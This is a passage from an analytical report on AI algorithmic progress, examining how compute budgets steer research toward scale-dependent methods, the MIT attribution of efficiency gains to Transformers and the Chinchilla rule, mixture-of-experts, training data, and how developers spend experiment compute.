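University researchers have much smaller budgets. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026) reports a 2024 survey in which a typical academic AI researcher could use about four GPUs, and 85% had no budget for cloud computing. These researchers have good reason to work on methods that suit small training runs, but industry has attracted many of their colleagues. *Towards Industrial Convergence* (2025) cites findings that about 70% of new PhDs went straight to industry and that companies produced all ten of the largest models in 2023. Funders can offset the lack of computing power a little. The National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource Pilot, a US programme that provides computing time, supported about 900 research teams and educators in its first two and a half years.

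Academics also work for publications and prestige, which may depend little on input prices. *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (2026) points out that economic models seldom examine publication norms, leaderboards or benchmark design. A leaderboard that ranks models by score alone favours methods that need enormous training runs, while the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small model as fast as possible, favours methods that work at small scale.

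Even where prices guide research, they can be a poor measure of scarcity. Cunningham and colleagues assume in their estimates that developers minimise costs, so that an input's share of research spending equals the percentage by which research effort rises when the developer uses 1% more of it. This equality fails if a company can't buy as many chips as it wants at the going price, because an extra chip is then worth more to the company than it costs. The company therefore has a stronger reason to save compute than its spending suggests. US export controls have put Chinese developers in this position. In *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026) found that Chinese research put relatively more emphasis on compute efficiency after the controls of 2022.

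### An example with two methods

Suppose a laboratory can develop one of two methods, described here with invented numbers. Method P is scale-independent and always cuts the compute needed for a given result by a factor of 3. Method Q is scale-dependent and cuts it by a factor of (T/10²⁰)^0.25, where T now stands for training compute in FLOP instead of relative technology.

| Training compute, T (FLOP) | Gain from P | Gain from Q |
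|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁹ | 3 | 0.56 |
| 10²⁰ | 3 | 1 |
| 10²¹ | 3 | 1.8 |
| 8.1 × 10²¹ | 3 | 3 |
| 10²³ | 3 | 5.6 |
| 10²⁴ | 3 | 10 |

At 10¹⁹ FLOP, Q has a gain of 0.56, so a developer who adopts it needs about 1.8 times as much compute as before. Q breaks even at 10²⁰ FLOP, matches P at about 8.1 × 10²¹ and reduces the compute needed by a factor of 10 at 10²⁴.

A laboratory that starts with 10²⁰ FLOP and increases its budget fourfold a year reaches the crossing point in about 3.2 years. If Q takes two years to develop, the laboratory must start work on it by year 1.2 to have it ready by then. At the budget it has in year 1.2, Q would save only a factor of 1.5, half as much as P.

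It may be worth starting even earlier. Suppose either method takes two years to develop, and the laboratory then uses it for five yearly training runs, in years 2 to 6. Q gives gains of 2, 2.8, 4, 5.7 and 8, with a geometric mean of 4, while P gives 3 every time. So a laboratory that cares about all five runs equally should start on Q immediately, even though Q would save nothing at its present budget.

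The choice depends on how much compute the laboratory expects to have. If its budget grew only 1.5-fold a year, Q would take nearly 11 years to catch up with P, and P would be better in all five runs. If the budget grew fourfold for two years and then stopped, a laboratory that had chosen Q would be left with a gain of 2. A forecast of compute growth can therefore influence research years before the compute arrives, and a wrong forecast can lead the laboratory to make the wrong choice.

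Q also makes effective compute grow faster after the laboratory adopts it. With Q, a run of T FLOP matches a run of T^1.25/10⁵ FLOP with the old method, so a fourfold increase in T raises effective compute 5.7-fold. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* likewise treats scale-dependent progress as a higher exponent in the scaling law. Anyone who measured algorithmic progress as a residual would record a 1.4-fold gain every year, called the adoption effect, even if the laboratory had invented nothing since Q.

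The example so far assumes that the laboratory knows Q's formula. Researchers who can only run tests would see that Q does harm at 10¹⁹ FLOP and might drop it. If they also tested it at 10¹⁸, where the gain is 0.32, they would see that it improves with scale. But to find where Q overtakes P, they would have to extend this trend about 800-fold beyond their largest test. If they measured the gain at 10¹⁹ correctly but estimated the exponent as 0.20 or 0.30 instead of 0.25, their estimate of the crossing point would move to 4.3 × 10²² or 2.7 × 10²¹ FLOP. With budgets growing fourfold a year, the wait would be 4.4 or 2.4 years. A laboratory that can run tests at 10²² FLOP can compare Q and P there directly instead of extrapolating.

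Larger tests also make a method like Q easier to notice, according to Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*. Researchers usually compare a clumsy first version of a new method with an old one that others have spent years tuning. If a clumsy version of Q achieves half the proper gain, it still does harm at 10²¹ FLOP but saves a factor of 5 at 10²⁴. This is an experiment effect because it helps researchers find Q whether or not they were looking for such methods.

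Real methods can resemble Q. Rotary position embeddings, which encode word order, are common in large models, but tests in *Architectural Trade-offs in Small Language Models Under Compute Constraints* (2025) suggest that they may not help small ones. Other methods get worse with scale. Forethought cites evidence that filtering the training data helps when compute is scarce, but that not filtering at all is best with enough compute. A laboratory with a growing budget should be wary of such methods even if they look better than P today.

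### When better algorithms outrun compute

Standard models of AI progress treat all algorithms as if they were like P. In an appendix, Cunningham and colleagues write the usual assumption as

capability = A × T

where A is the quality of the algorithms, which analysts measure as the residual, capability divided by T. If A doubles, capability doubles, whatever happens to T.

They then consider an extreme alternative in which better algorithms work only with more compute:

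capability = min(A, T) × T

Here min(A, T) means the smaller of A and T. While A is below T, the two formulas give the same answer. Once A exceeds T, better algorithms no longer raise capability, which stays at T × T. The table shows this in arbitrary units.

| Algorithms, A | Training compute, T | Capability if A × T | Capability if min(A, T) × T |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
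| 1,000 | 100 | 100,000 | 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 1,000,000 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |

With T at 100, improving A from 10 to 100 raises capability tenfold under both formulas. Improving A further to 1,000 raises capability another tenfold under the usual formula but has no effect under the alternative. If T then rises from 100 to 1,000, capability rises tenfold under the usual formula and a hundredfold under the alternative, because developers can now use the algorithms they already had. Under the alternative, an analyst who divided capability by T would see the residual rise from 100 to 1,000 and record tenfold algorithmic progress, even though no one had developed new algorithms in that period.

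As long as compute stays ahead of algorithms, the two formulas fit history equally well. Their predictions diverge sharply if compute stops growing while research continues, or if AI systems suddenly make research much faster. A thousandfold improvement in algorithms would make AI a thousand times more capable under the usual formula, but under the alternative it would help only until A reached T.

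Researchers can distinguish the formulas by testing the same algorithms at several scales. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) did this for language models and attributes 88% of the efficiency gain between 2012 and 2023, measured on a logarithmic scale, to scale-dependent changes. Cunningham and colleagues consider this research conclusive evidence against A × T. The 88% figure is less certain because it relies on extrapolating from the experiments to much larger runs.

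The true relationship probably lies between the formulas. Q, for example, gives a smaller gain at small scale but imposes no ceiling, and a laboratory with fixed compute could still look for another method to add to it. Ho and colleagues point out that if progress is scale-dependent, a larger fixed budget may allow a larger gain. How much a halt in compute growth would slow progress could then depend on when the halt came.

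### Two explanations for the dependence on scale

Past progress may have depended on scale because good algorithms need a lot of compute. Or researchers may have found large-scale methods because they knew compute was growing and looked for methods that would use it. Cunningham and colleagues introduce the second possibility by imagining a world in which people know exactly which model designs would lead to superintelligence but lack the compute to use them. They ask why we don't live in that world. One answer they give is that researchers short of compute have no incentive to look for such designs and no way to validate them.

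The lack of incentive to develop Q is a direction effect, and the inability to validate it is an experiment effect. A company with plenty of chips for experiments could validate Q but would have no use for it if it expected its training runs to stay small. A professor with eight GPUs might want the credit for inventing Q, expecting others to have larger budgets one day, but couldn't show that it works.

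The history of the Transformer counts against both reasons to some extent. Barnett estimates that all the experiments in the original paper took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP on a single machine with eight GPUs. Researchers could have developed about half of 36 innovations in the pre-training of two leading open models with no more compute than it took to train GPT-2. These estimates leave out failed experiments and later tests of whether a method holds up at scale, so validation may still have taken a lot of compute even where the initial discovery took little. Researchers also had an incentive to look for the Transformer at small scale. Forethought reports an estimate that it was already about six times as efficient as the older design at 10¹⁵ FLOP, where Q would be far worse than useless. A field without much compute can find a large-scale method by accident if the method also helps at small scale.

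Developers with less compute than their competitors sometimes still look for large-scale methods. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, trained its V3 model with about a tenth of the chip-hours that Meta used for its largest Llama 3.1 model, and on weaker chips. Yet its most effective innovations work best at scale, according to Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*. Although DeepSeek had less compute than its American competitors, its training run was still enormous, so it had good reason to look for methods suited to large runs.

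If researchers found large-scale methods because they were looking for them, they might also find good small-scale methods once they had a reason to look. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that this could happen under a long-term limit on compute, or if an AI system had to improve itself without additional compute. Rapid self-improvement might then be feasible, but "only via some kind of 'directed technical change'". Academic groups already look for small-scale methods to some extent. Barnett also finds it plausible that strict compute limits would shift research toward innovations that take less compute to develop and are more useful to small systems.

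Such methods may be scarce even when the incentive to look for them is stronger. In Popp's study, energy patenting fell while energy prices were still rising, apparently because inventors had used up the better opportunities. Forethought describes a similar risk for AI, in which each increase in compute unlocks a new pool of algorithms. If compute stopped growing, researchers would have to keep searching pools they had already partly explored. But Forethought also notes that the pools may differ greatly in size, so past progress at small scale may be a poor guide to how much remains to be found at today's scale.

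### The missing formal model

No published formal model from 2025 or 2026 seems to have AI developers choose between methods for small and large training runs. Cunningham and colleagues leave directed technical change for future work. In existing models, compute can affect how much algorithmic progress occurs, but not what kind. For example, Whitfill and colleagues make progress depend on experiment compute, while *GATE* reduces all algorithmic progress to one dimension, which Epoch AI lists as a limitation.

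Some models distinguish between progress that lets AI systems run on less compute and progress that lets them be trained with less. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) treats the two as separate cases. Cunningham and colleagues include both at once in another appendix, with an equation for each. The same researchers appear in both equations, so a laboratory never has to choose which problem they work on.

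Tadepalli's model separates efficiency, the amount of research an AI system does per unit of compute, from capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do. Both rise at fixed rates as technology advances, and efficiency is the more likely bottleneck in 80% of the simulations. A laboratory in that position would have good reason to move researchers from capability to efficiency, which could ease the bottleneck, but the model's assumptions rule this out.

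Adding the choice would require something like Kennedy's innovation possibility frontier, which would show how much progress on large training runs a laboratory must give up to make more progress on small ones. Acemoglu's formulas don't give this trade-off because they describe research on two different inputs, not two scales of the same input. Without an estimate of the trade-off, we can work out which methods a laboratory would want at a given budget, as with P and Q, but not how quickly it would find them.

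## How much of measured progress grows with scale

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated in 2024 that better methods cut the compute needed to train a language model to a given performance about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, released in November 2025 and revised a year later, Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT tried to trace this gain to particular inventions. They attribute most of the gain they can explain to two changes that, like method Q in the earlier example, save more as training runs get larger.

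### What the parts are worth in a small model

If every improvement were scale-independent, like method P, researchers could measure them all with little compute. They could run ablations on a small modern model, putting back one old part at a time and measuring how much more compute the model then needed. Gundlach and colleagues did this with a Transformer of 3.6 million parameters, comparing the compute each version needed to reach a loss of 5.3. Loss is the error in predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word).

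| Newer part | Older part | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Rescaling the data before each layer | Rescaling it afterwards | 1.87× |
| AdamW, which adjusts the step size for each parameter | Plain gradient descent | 1.67× |
| Rotary position embeddings | The original Transformer's position encoding | 1.44× |
| SwiGLU activation function | GeLU | 1.17× |
| A simpler rescaling formula (RMSNorm) | Layer normalisation | 1.09× |
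| Newer learning-rate schedules | Older schedules | under 1.05× |

The gain from rotary embeddings counts against the suggestion that they may not help small models.

These gains don't multiply. Gundlach and colleagues also put four older parts back into a Transformer at once. If the separate gains multiplied, the modern version would be 3.55 times as efficient as this one, but it was only 1.33 times as efficient. They compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it might perform worse than it did in the Model T. An ablation can therefore make a part look more valuable than it was when developers first adopted it.

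Gundlach and colleagues also compared the modern Transformer with a long short-term memory network, or LSTM, the leading design for language before 2017. An LSTM reads text one token at a time and keeps a running memory, while a Transformer processes all the tokens in a passage at once. At a loss of 5.3, the modern Transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM. They estimate from other published work that the changes they didn't test add less than a factor of 10. The total gain at small scale is therefore under 100-fold, which leaves a factor of more than 200 to explain.

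### Scaling curves for old and new designs

To see whether the gains grow, Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs, old-style Transformers and modern Transformers in a range of sizes, from 1.6 million to 29 million parameters. They then fitted a curve to the best loss each design reached at each amount of compute:

loss = 1.9 + A × C^(−α)

Here C is training compute, A is a constant for each design, and 1.9 is the loss even a perfect model would have, because text can't be predicted exactly. The exponent α determines how fast the rest of the loss falls as compute grows. It was 0.067 for the LSTM, 0.089 for the old-style Transformer and 0.093 for the modern one.

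Small differences in α have large effects over a wide range of compute. If one developer increases the compute used to train a modern Transformer tenfold, a developer using LSTMs needs to increase theirs by a factor of 10^(0.093/0.067), or about 24, to keep up. The Transformer's compute-equivalent gain therefore grows about 2.4-fold with every tenfold increase in training compute. In the first version of the paper, the measured gain rose from 6.3-fold at about 10¹⁵ FLOP to 26-fold at about 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP.

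The same calculation for the two Transformers gives growth of only about 1.1-fold for every tenfold increase in compute, so Gundlach and colleagues treat the later refinements as scale-independent. This is an approximation, since that growth would compound to about 1.7-fold over five tenfold increases.

### From Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla's

The other scale-dependent change is in how developers divide a training budget between a larger model and more text. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended using most of any increase in compute to enlarge the model. With ten times as much compute, a developer following their rule would make the model about 5.4 times as large and use about 1.9 times as much text. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that the two should grow about equally, each by a factor of roughly 3.2 for the same increase in compute. This is called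 the Chinchilla rule, after the model DeepMind trained to test it. Later researchers traced the error in Kaplan's rule partly to the small size of the models in the 2020 study.

Gundlach and colleagues worked out the cost of this error mathematically. They took the Chinchilla team's formula for loss as correct and calculated how much compute a developer would waste by following Kaplan's rule. Their equation gives these gains from switching:

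| Training compute under Kaplan's rule (FLOP) | Gain from switching to the Chinchilla rule |
|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ | 2.6× |
| 10¹⁹ | 1.0× |
| 10²⁰ | 1.2× |
| 10²² | 3.4× |
| 10²³ | 7.3× |
| 10²⁴ | 18× |

Around 10¹⁹ FLOP the two rules give nearly the same result, so following Kaplan's rule wasted almost no compute at that scale. The waste became large only as training runs grew. The calculation assumes that developers followed Kaplan's rule exactly, so it overstates the gain for anyone who was already using more text than the rule prescribed.

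### Adding up the gains

The revised paper estimates a total gain of 3,360-fold since 2012 at the compute typical of notable models in 2023. The move from LSTMs to Transformers accounts for 352-fold and the switch to the Chinchilla rule for 3.7-fold, which together make up 88% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. The remaining factor of about 2.6 comes from everything that Gundlach and colleagues treat as scale-independent.

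The first version gave larger totals, with a gain of 6,930-fold by 2023 and 21,400-fold for the larger training runs of 2025. The move to Transformers contributed a factor of 846 to the 2025 figure, and the Chinchilla rule contributed a factor of nearly ten. The revision halved the total for 2023 but hardly changed the share that depends on scale, which had been 89%. The 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues had estimated is about 6.5 times the revised total. Better data, better tokenizers (the programs that cut text into tokens) and many small improvements that nobody has measured separately could explain some of the difference.

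Forethought used the first version to estimate progress if training compute had stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP. The same inventions would have raised algorithmic efficiency 155-fold by 2025 instead of 21,400-fold, doubling it about every 13 months instead of every seven. Nearly all of the 155-fold gain comes from the Transformer, so a field that already had Transformers and kept its compute fixed would have recorded much less progress still.

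### Progress compared with what?

When efficiency gains depend on scale, the measured rate of progress depends on which old method an analyst uses for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of modern Transformers that share the same mixture-of-experts design and differ only in training compute, which grows at the historical rate of about 4.2-fold a year. Compared with LSTMs, the models seem to become 63% more efficient each year, because the Transformer's advantage grows with compute. Compared with dense Transformers, which use all their parameters for every token, the models show no improvement, because Gundlach and colleagues assume that the gain from mixture-of-experts is twofold at every scale.

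Both calculations are correct, but they measure different things. Comparing against LSTMs shows how much worse off developers would be if they had never adopted Transformers. That gap can widen for decades even if no one improves on today's models.

This also limits what the 88% figure can explain. When Ho and colleagues estimated a sixfold yearly gain in 2025, they used Meta's LLaMA models, which are dense Transformers, to measure the effect of compute. The Transformer's growing advantage over LSTMs can't contribute to that estimate, because LLaMA has the same advantage. The gain must come from other sources, such as better data, post-training or newer designs that scale better than LLaMA.

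### How far the extrapolation holds

The largest LSTM run used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, and the largest Transformer run used about 10¹⁸. In his review for Epoch AI, Ho objects that the paper's first version extrapolated the curves from these runs by about five orders of magnitude, to 10²³ FLOP. Even the finding that gains depend on scale might hold only over part of that range. Gundlach told him that the project had little compute, and the final experiments took three days on eight older GPUs.

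In the revision, Gundlach and colleagues tested how much the result depends on the slopes by making the gap between the LSTM and Transformer exponents 25% smaller or larger, while keeping the curves fixed to the measured results at 10¹⁶ FLOP. The total for 2023 then ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. The total is therefore very uncertain, but the two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the gain in both cases.

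Older results allow a rough check at larger scale. Using translation scores, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, estimate that the original Transformer needed 20 to 50 times less compute than its 2017 competitors, with training runs of about 3 × 10¹⁸ to 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. The first version of the MIT paper extrapolates to a gain of about 91-fold at the scale where the Transformer appeared. The competitors weren't all LSTMs and the task was different, so the two estimates are unlikely to match closely. The comparison supports a gain well above the sixfold seen in the smallest models, though perhaps below the extrapolated figure.

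A badly tuned LSTM would also exaggerate the Transformer's advantage. Gundlach and colleagues tuned the learning rate separately for each design. They found that LSTMs with two layers did worse than those with one at every size, and that the LSTM improved without dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training. But they acknowledge that there is little research on scaling LSTMs, whereas the field spent years learning to scale Transformers. Tuning the LSTM thoroughly at every size might narrow the gap in slopes. They also left out recurrent networks designed after 2018, so their result applies only to the LSTMs of that time.

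The experiments cover only pre-training and count only operations. They leave out reasoning models, which Ho and a colleague estimate were worth about a tenfold increase in pre-training compute on some benchmarks. They also miss FlashAttention, which uses a chip's memory better and saves time without reducing the number of operations. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a 2026 blog post, adds that the experiments omit methods that let models handle long texts. The post points out that even without these methods, the first version of the MIT calculation explained nearly all of the gain that Ho and colleagues had estimated. If the methods contributed to that estimate, some other part of the calculation must be too large. The revised calculation has a lower total, which leaves more of the gain for these methods to explain.

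### Mixture-of-experts

Gundlach and colleagues didn't test mixture-of-experts models, which are hard to train well at small scale. They estimated from earlier studies that these models give at most a twofold gain, and treated that gain as constant across scales. Newer studies suggest the gain is larger and grows with compute.

The most detailed evidence comes from *Towards Greater Leverage* (Tian, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a study of mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their sub-networks, or experts, for each token. The team, at the Chinese company Ant Group, trained more than 300 models with up to 28 billion parameters and measured how much more compute a dense model needed to reach the same loss as a mixture-of-experts model. They tuned the two kinds separately because their best settings differ. Using fewer of the experts for each token increased this compute advantage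 at every budget they tested, and the advantage of any given design grew with training compute.

For a model that uses about 3% of its experts at a time, the formula fitted by Tian and colleagues predicts a gain of about 2.9-fold at 10¹⁸ FLOP, 4.6-fold at 10²⁰ and 7.2-fold at 10²². Each tenfold increase in compute raises the gain by about 26%, much less than the 2.4-fold growth of the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM. Tian and colleagues tested the prediction for 10²² FLOP by training two models on the same trillion tokens. A mixture-of-experts model that used 0.85 billion parameters per token slightly outperformed a dense model with 6.1 billion, at about a seventh of the compute. They had fitted the formula to runs of at most 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP, so the comparison tested extrapolation, though with only one pair of models.

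Krajewski, Ludziejewski and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts*, also found that the advantage over dense models widens with scale. Forethought reads their results as a 20-fold gain at 10²⁰ FLOP, about four times what the formula from Tian and colleagues gives. *Improving MoE Compute Efficiency by Composing Weight and Data Sparsity* (2026) also found larger gains at larger scale for a related technique that lets the model skip some of the expert computation for some tokens. However, the theoretical analysis in *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) describes conditions in which the gain would level off because adding experts mostly changes the constant in the scaling law, not the exponent.

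All of these comparisons count only operations, but extra experts take up memory even when a token doesn't use them. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) concludes that a FLOP budget alone can't determine how many experts a model should have. This would explain why Tian and colleagues got their best results with the largest number of experts they tried. Developers have to stop adding experts earlier, when the extra memory and communication between chips outweigh the saved operations. The gain in practice is therefore smaller than the gain in FLOP, and it depends on the hardware.

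If the mixture-of-experts gain grows with scale, the MIT paper understates the importance of scale, as Forethought argues. Moving just this twofold gain into the scale-dependent group could raise that group's share from 88% to about 97%. In the example about comparisons, replacing the constant factor of two with the formula from Tian and colleagues would raise the same series of models' yearly progress against dense Transformers from zero to about 16%.

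### Other methods, optimizers and reinforcement learning

Sanderson and colleagues classified seven methods as compute-dependent or compute-independent, which roughly means scale-dependent or scale-independent. They estimated each method's gain from published results, then tested five of the methods in models with about 50 million and 110 million parameters.

| Method | Classification | Gain from published results | Gain at 50 million | Gain at 110 million |
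|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Dependent | 20–50× | | |
| Mixture-of-experts | Dependent | 7–11× | | |
| Sparse attention | Dependent | 4.8–7× | 0.52× | 0.96× |
| Multi-query attention | Dependent | 1× | 0.67× | 0.93× |
| Rotary embeddings | Independent | 1.7× | 1.87× | 1.35× |
| Layer normalisation | Independent | 1.67× | 1.84× | 1.42× |
| FlashAttention | Independent | 1× | 1.06× | 1.00× |
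| The three independent methods combined | Independent | | 3.48× | 1.80× |

Attention is the part of a Transformer that relates each token to the others. Sparse attention reduces computation by relating each token to only some of them, and multi-query attention saves memory by sharing stored data. Both had a negative net effect in the smaller model and roughly no net effect in the larger one, so they improved with scale as Sanderson and colleagues expected. But neither gave a clear benefit at the sizes tested, and the evidence that they help in large models comes from other researchers.

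The losses and gains reported for the larger model also conflict. Both attention methods finished with a lower loss than the standard model, so by Sanderson and colleagues' definition, the methods' gains should be at least 1, not 0.96 and 0.93. If the losses are right, both methods improved more with model size than the table shows.

Even the methods classified as scale-independent had a combined gain that fell by nearly half when the model roughly doubled in size. This could be a result of the experiment's design, which used only two sizes and a fixed number of training steps. But a method that helps at both sizes isn't necessarily strictly scale-independent, and its gain could be small at the scale of a commercial model.

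Optimizers, the procedures that adjust a model's parameters during training, show this pattern more clearly. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025) compares ten in models with 0.1 billion to 1.2 billion parameters. Inventors had often claimed that their new optimizers trained models 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW, the standard choice. With every optimizer carefully tuned, including AdamW, the best new ones were 1.4 times as fast as AdamW in the smallest models and only 1.1 times as fast in the largest. Gundlach and colleagues found that AdamW's advantage over plain gradient descent hardly changed with scale. At least one active line of research has therefore produced gains that stay the same or shrink as models grow.

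Much less is known about reinforcement learning, which has driven much of the recent progress in reasoning. Developers give a model problems whose answers a program can check, then train it to repeat what worked. A model that almost never succeeds has little to repeat, so the method should work badly below some level of ability. Forethought cites several studies in which small models improved less and levelled off sooner than large ones. Ho adds that reasoning training would probably have been wasted on a model as weak as GPT-2. He also cites Khatri and colleagues (2025), who found that better reinforcement-learning algorithms changed the slope of the training curve, so their advantage depended on how much compute this training used.

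Gundlach and colleagues published a curve relating the gain from Transformers to training compute, but nobody has published one for reinforcement learning. Such a curve would be hard to produce because reinforcement learning comes after several other training stages that each affect the result. Its main benefit may also be better performance on unfamiliar tasks, which researchers have no agreed way to measure. Forethought considers strong scale-dependence likely but says the evidence isn't conclusive.

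### The case for data

Better training text may also explain the measured progress. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, Beren Millidge (2025) compares Meta's Llama 2 with Qwen3, a later model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The two have nearly identical designs, yet Qwen3 performs far better. Millidge attributes most of the difference to Qwen3's training data, which is larger and contains a great deal of synthetic mathematics, code and question-answering made to resemble benchmark tasks. Llama 2 was trained mostly on ordinary web pages. The main data-labelling companies also had revenues of around a billion dollars each, much of it apparently from AI developers, which suggests that developers find such data valuable.

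Millidge bases his argument on experience in the field and calls it "theoretically just vibes". To test it, he proposed training old and new designs on old and new data with the same compute. A year later, Patel and Han ran a similar experiment and found a 12-fold gain from data and a 3.7-fold gain from model recipes, which supports him at small scale. They scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks because losses on different collections of text aren't comparable.

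The two gains overlap. Patel and Han's combination of the newest recipe with the newest data improved efficiency 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over the six years. This was well below the product of the separate gains, as in the MIT ablations.

The value of improving training data can also rise or fall with scale. Patel and Han suspect that filtering loses its value in large models because these have room to learn from mediocre text as well as good text. But the size of the collection matters more at larger scales. The collection they used for 2019 contains about 9 billion tokens. By the Chinchilla rule of about 20 tokens per parameter, a run of 10¹⁹ FLOP, the largest in their experiment, needs only about 6 billion. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP needs nearly 2 trillion, so a developer with only the 2019 collection would have to repeat it about 200 times. The experiment therefore couldn't measure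 most of the value of assembling more text.

Some progress in data also comes from compute used to train other models. In distillation, developers train a small model on the output of a larger one. Ho gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the larger model's abilities with about 3% of its training compute. Analysts usually count only the small model's compute, so they record a large efficiency gain that would have been impossible without the larger model. Developers also benefit from earlier compute when they use a strong model to write training data for other models.

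The data explanation and the scale explanation partly concern different measurements. Gundlach and colleagues used one collection of text throughout, so their experiments couldn't show gains from better data. The estimate they were trying to explain is based on how well models predict text. Data that resembles benchmark questions should matter more for estimates based on benchmark scores, such as the sixfold yearly gain of 2025. A developer can improve those scores by collecting the right examples, even if the model gets no better at predicting ordinary text.

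*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* roughly estimates how the sources of progress might combine. Andrej Karpathy's nanochat, a small open model, matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks for about $73 of computing, compared with about $43,000 in 2019. The post divides this 600-fold saving into 6-fold from cheaper hardware, 5-fold from better learning algorithms, 2.5-fold from better use of the hardware and 8-fold from better data. These factors are guesses chosen to fit the total, but the data factor is close to what Patel and Han measured. Because both models are small, the comparison leaves out any advantage that appears only at large scale.

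Ho gives weight to both data and scale-dependence but isn't sure that either fully explains the measured progress. He notes that AI capabilities improved over the year before his review without much growth in training compute, which scale-dependent methods can't explain by themselves. Better data and post-training are more natural explanations, though few of the estimates capture post-training well.

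### Which effect of compute the evidence supports

The scaling experiments support the adoption effect most directly. Once developers had the Transformer, its advantage over the LSTM could keep growing for years simply because they trained larger models. The size of the effect is uncertain, and the effect itself is better established for the decade after 2012 than for the years since 2023.

The Chinchilla rule probably involved the other effects too. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* suggests that the correction took until 2022 because Kaplan's error mattered little until training runs became very large, and because finding it required many expensive runs. The expense points to an experiment effect, since a field with less money might not have found the error at all. There was also a direction effect, because developers had a reason to look for the error once it mattered more.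 The timing is consistent with both effects, so it doesn't establish which was more important.

The direction effect would also explain why so much of the gain came from methods that favour large runs, as Cunningham and colleagues suggest. But the same pattern could arise even if researchers paid no attention to future compute. Suppose they invented some methods that worked better at small scale and others that worked better at large scale. Developers with growing budgets would keep only the ones that worked in large runs. Someone who later studied the methods still in use would find that most favoured large scale, even though researchers hadn't aimed for that.

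The optimizer results show that researchers produce methods whose advantage shrinks in larger models. To distinguish a change in what researchers look for from a change in what developers keep, we would need a record of the methods researchers tried, including abandoned ones, and evidence that the mix changed when researchers' access to compute changed.

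## Compute as an input to experiments

Most ideas that researchers try never reach a released model, and developers use a great deal of compute to find out which ones should. A researcher tries a change, such as a new optimizer, in a small model and, if the model improves, repeats the test in larger ones. The people who plan the next big training run then adopt the change or drop it. In *Turning compute into intelligence*, an interview in Air Street Press, an investor's publication, an Anthropic researcher says that results that hold up go to these planners so that the company can reduce its uncertainty before it commits the compute.

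### Testing ideas at increasing scale

In a hypothetical example, a laboratory plans a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP and has 1,000 ideas for improving it. It tests every idea in a small trial, the best 100 in a medium one and the best ten in a large one.

| Trial | Compute per trial (FLOP) | Ideas tested | Total compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 10¹⁹ | 1,000 | 10²² |
| Medium | 10²¹ | 100 | 10²³ |
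| Large | 10²³ | 10 | 10²⁴ |

The ten large trials take 90% of the compute. A laboratory with a tenth of the budget could put 100 ideas through the same process, ending with one large trial. Or it could start with all 1,000 ideas and skip the large trials, but it would have to choose changes for its main run using trials a thousand times smaller. If only six of the last ten ideas would help at full scale, it couldn't tell which six. A laboratory with less compute therefore has to test fewer ideas, accept less reliable tests, or do some of both.

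Reliable tests require repeated runs, even at one scale. Two training runs that differ only in their random starting values end with slightly different losses. Averaging several runs reduces this noise, but detecting a gain half as large takes four times as many runs. A researcher could easily miss a 2% saving in one small trial, even though it would be worth millions of dollars in a run that costs hundreds of millions.

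The tests also need more compute as models grow. If the final run becomes five times as large, a trial at a tenth of its size takes five times as many operations. To keep running the same number of trials at the same relative size, researchers have to increase experiment compute as fast as training compute, unless they get better at predicting large runs from small ones.

Alex Paino has remarked that many innovations disappoint at large scale, which suggests that results in small models often fail to predict results in large ones. Henry Josephson, in a guest post for Epoch AI, reports that the improvements that help most at scale also take the most compute to find and validate. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, add that ideas from outside the major companies may be less useful to those companies because nobody knows whether the ideas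 will work in the largest models. But companies rarely publish their failed trials, so it's hard to say how often an idea works in a small model and fails in a large one.

### How developers spend research compute

Josh You of Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024. About a tenth of this went to the final training runs of models it released. The rest went to trial runs, synthetic data, basic research and other development work, so not all of it was strictly experiment compute.

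The estimate relies on press reports about documents OpenAI showed investors, which included projections for the last quarter of 2024. The reports gave $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research, with the research cost spread over "multiple years". The estimate assumes that the $1 billion was one year's share of a cost spread over two years, so it counts $2 billion for research in 2024.

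Two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, published better figures for their total spending when they sold shares in January 2026. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares these totals with the estimated cost of training the models each company released.

| Developer | Period | R&D compute spending | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
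| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

These are shares of spending. Chips often sit idle between experiments or while engineers fix a failed job, so final runs probably account for a larger share of the operations than of the spending.

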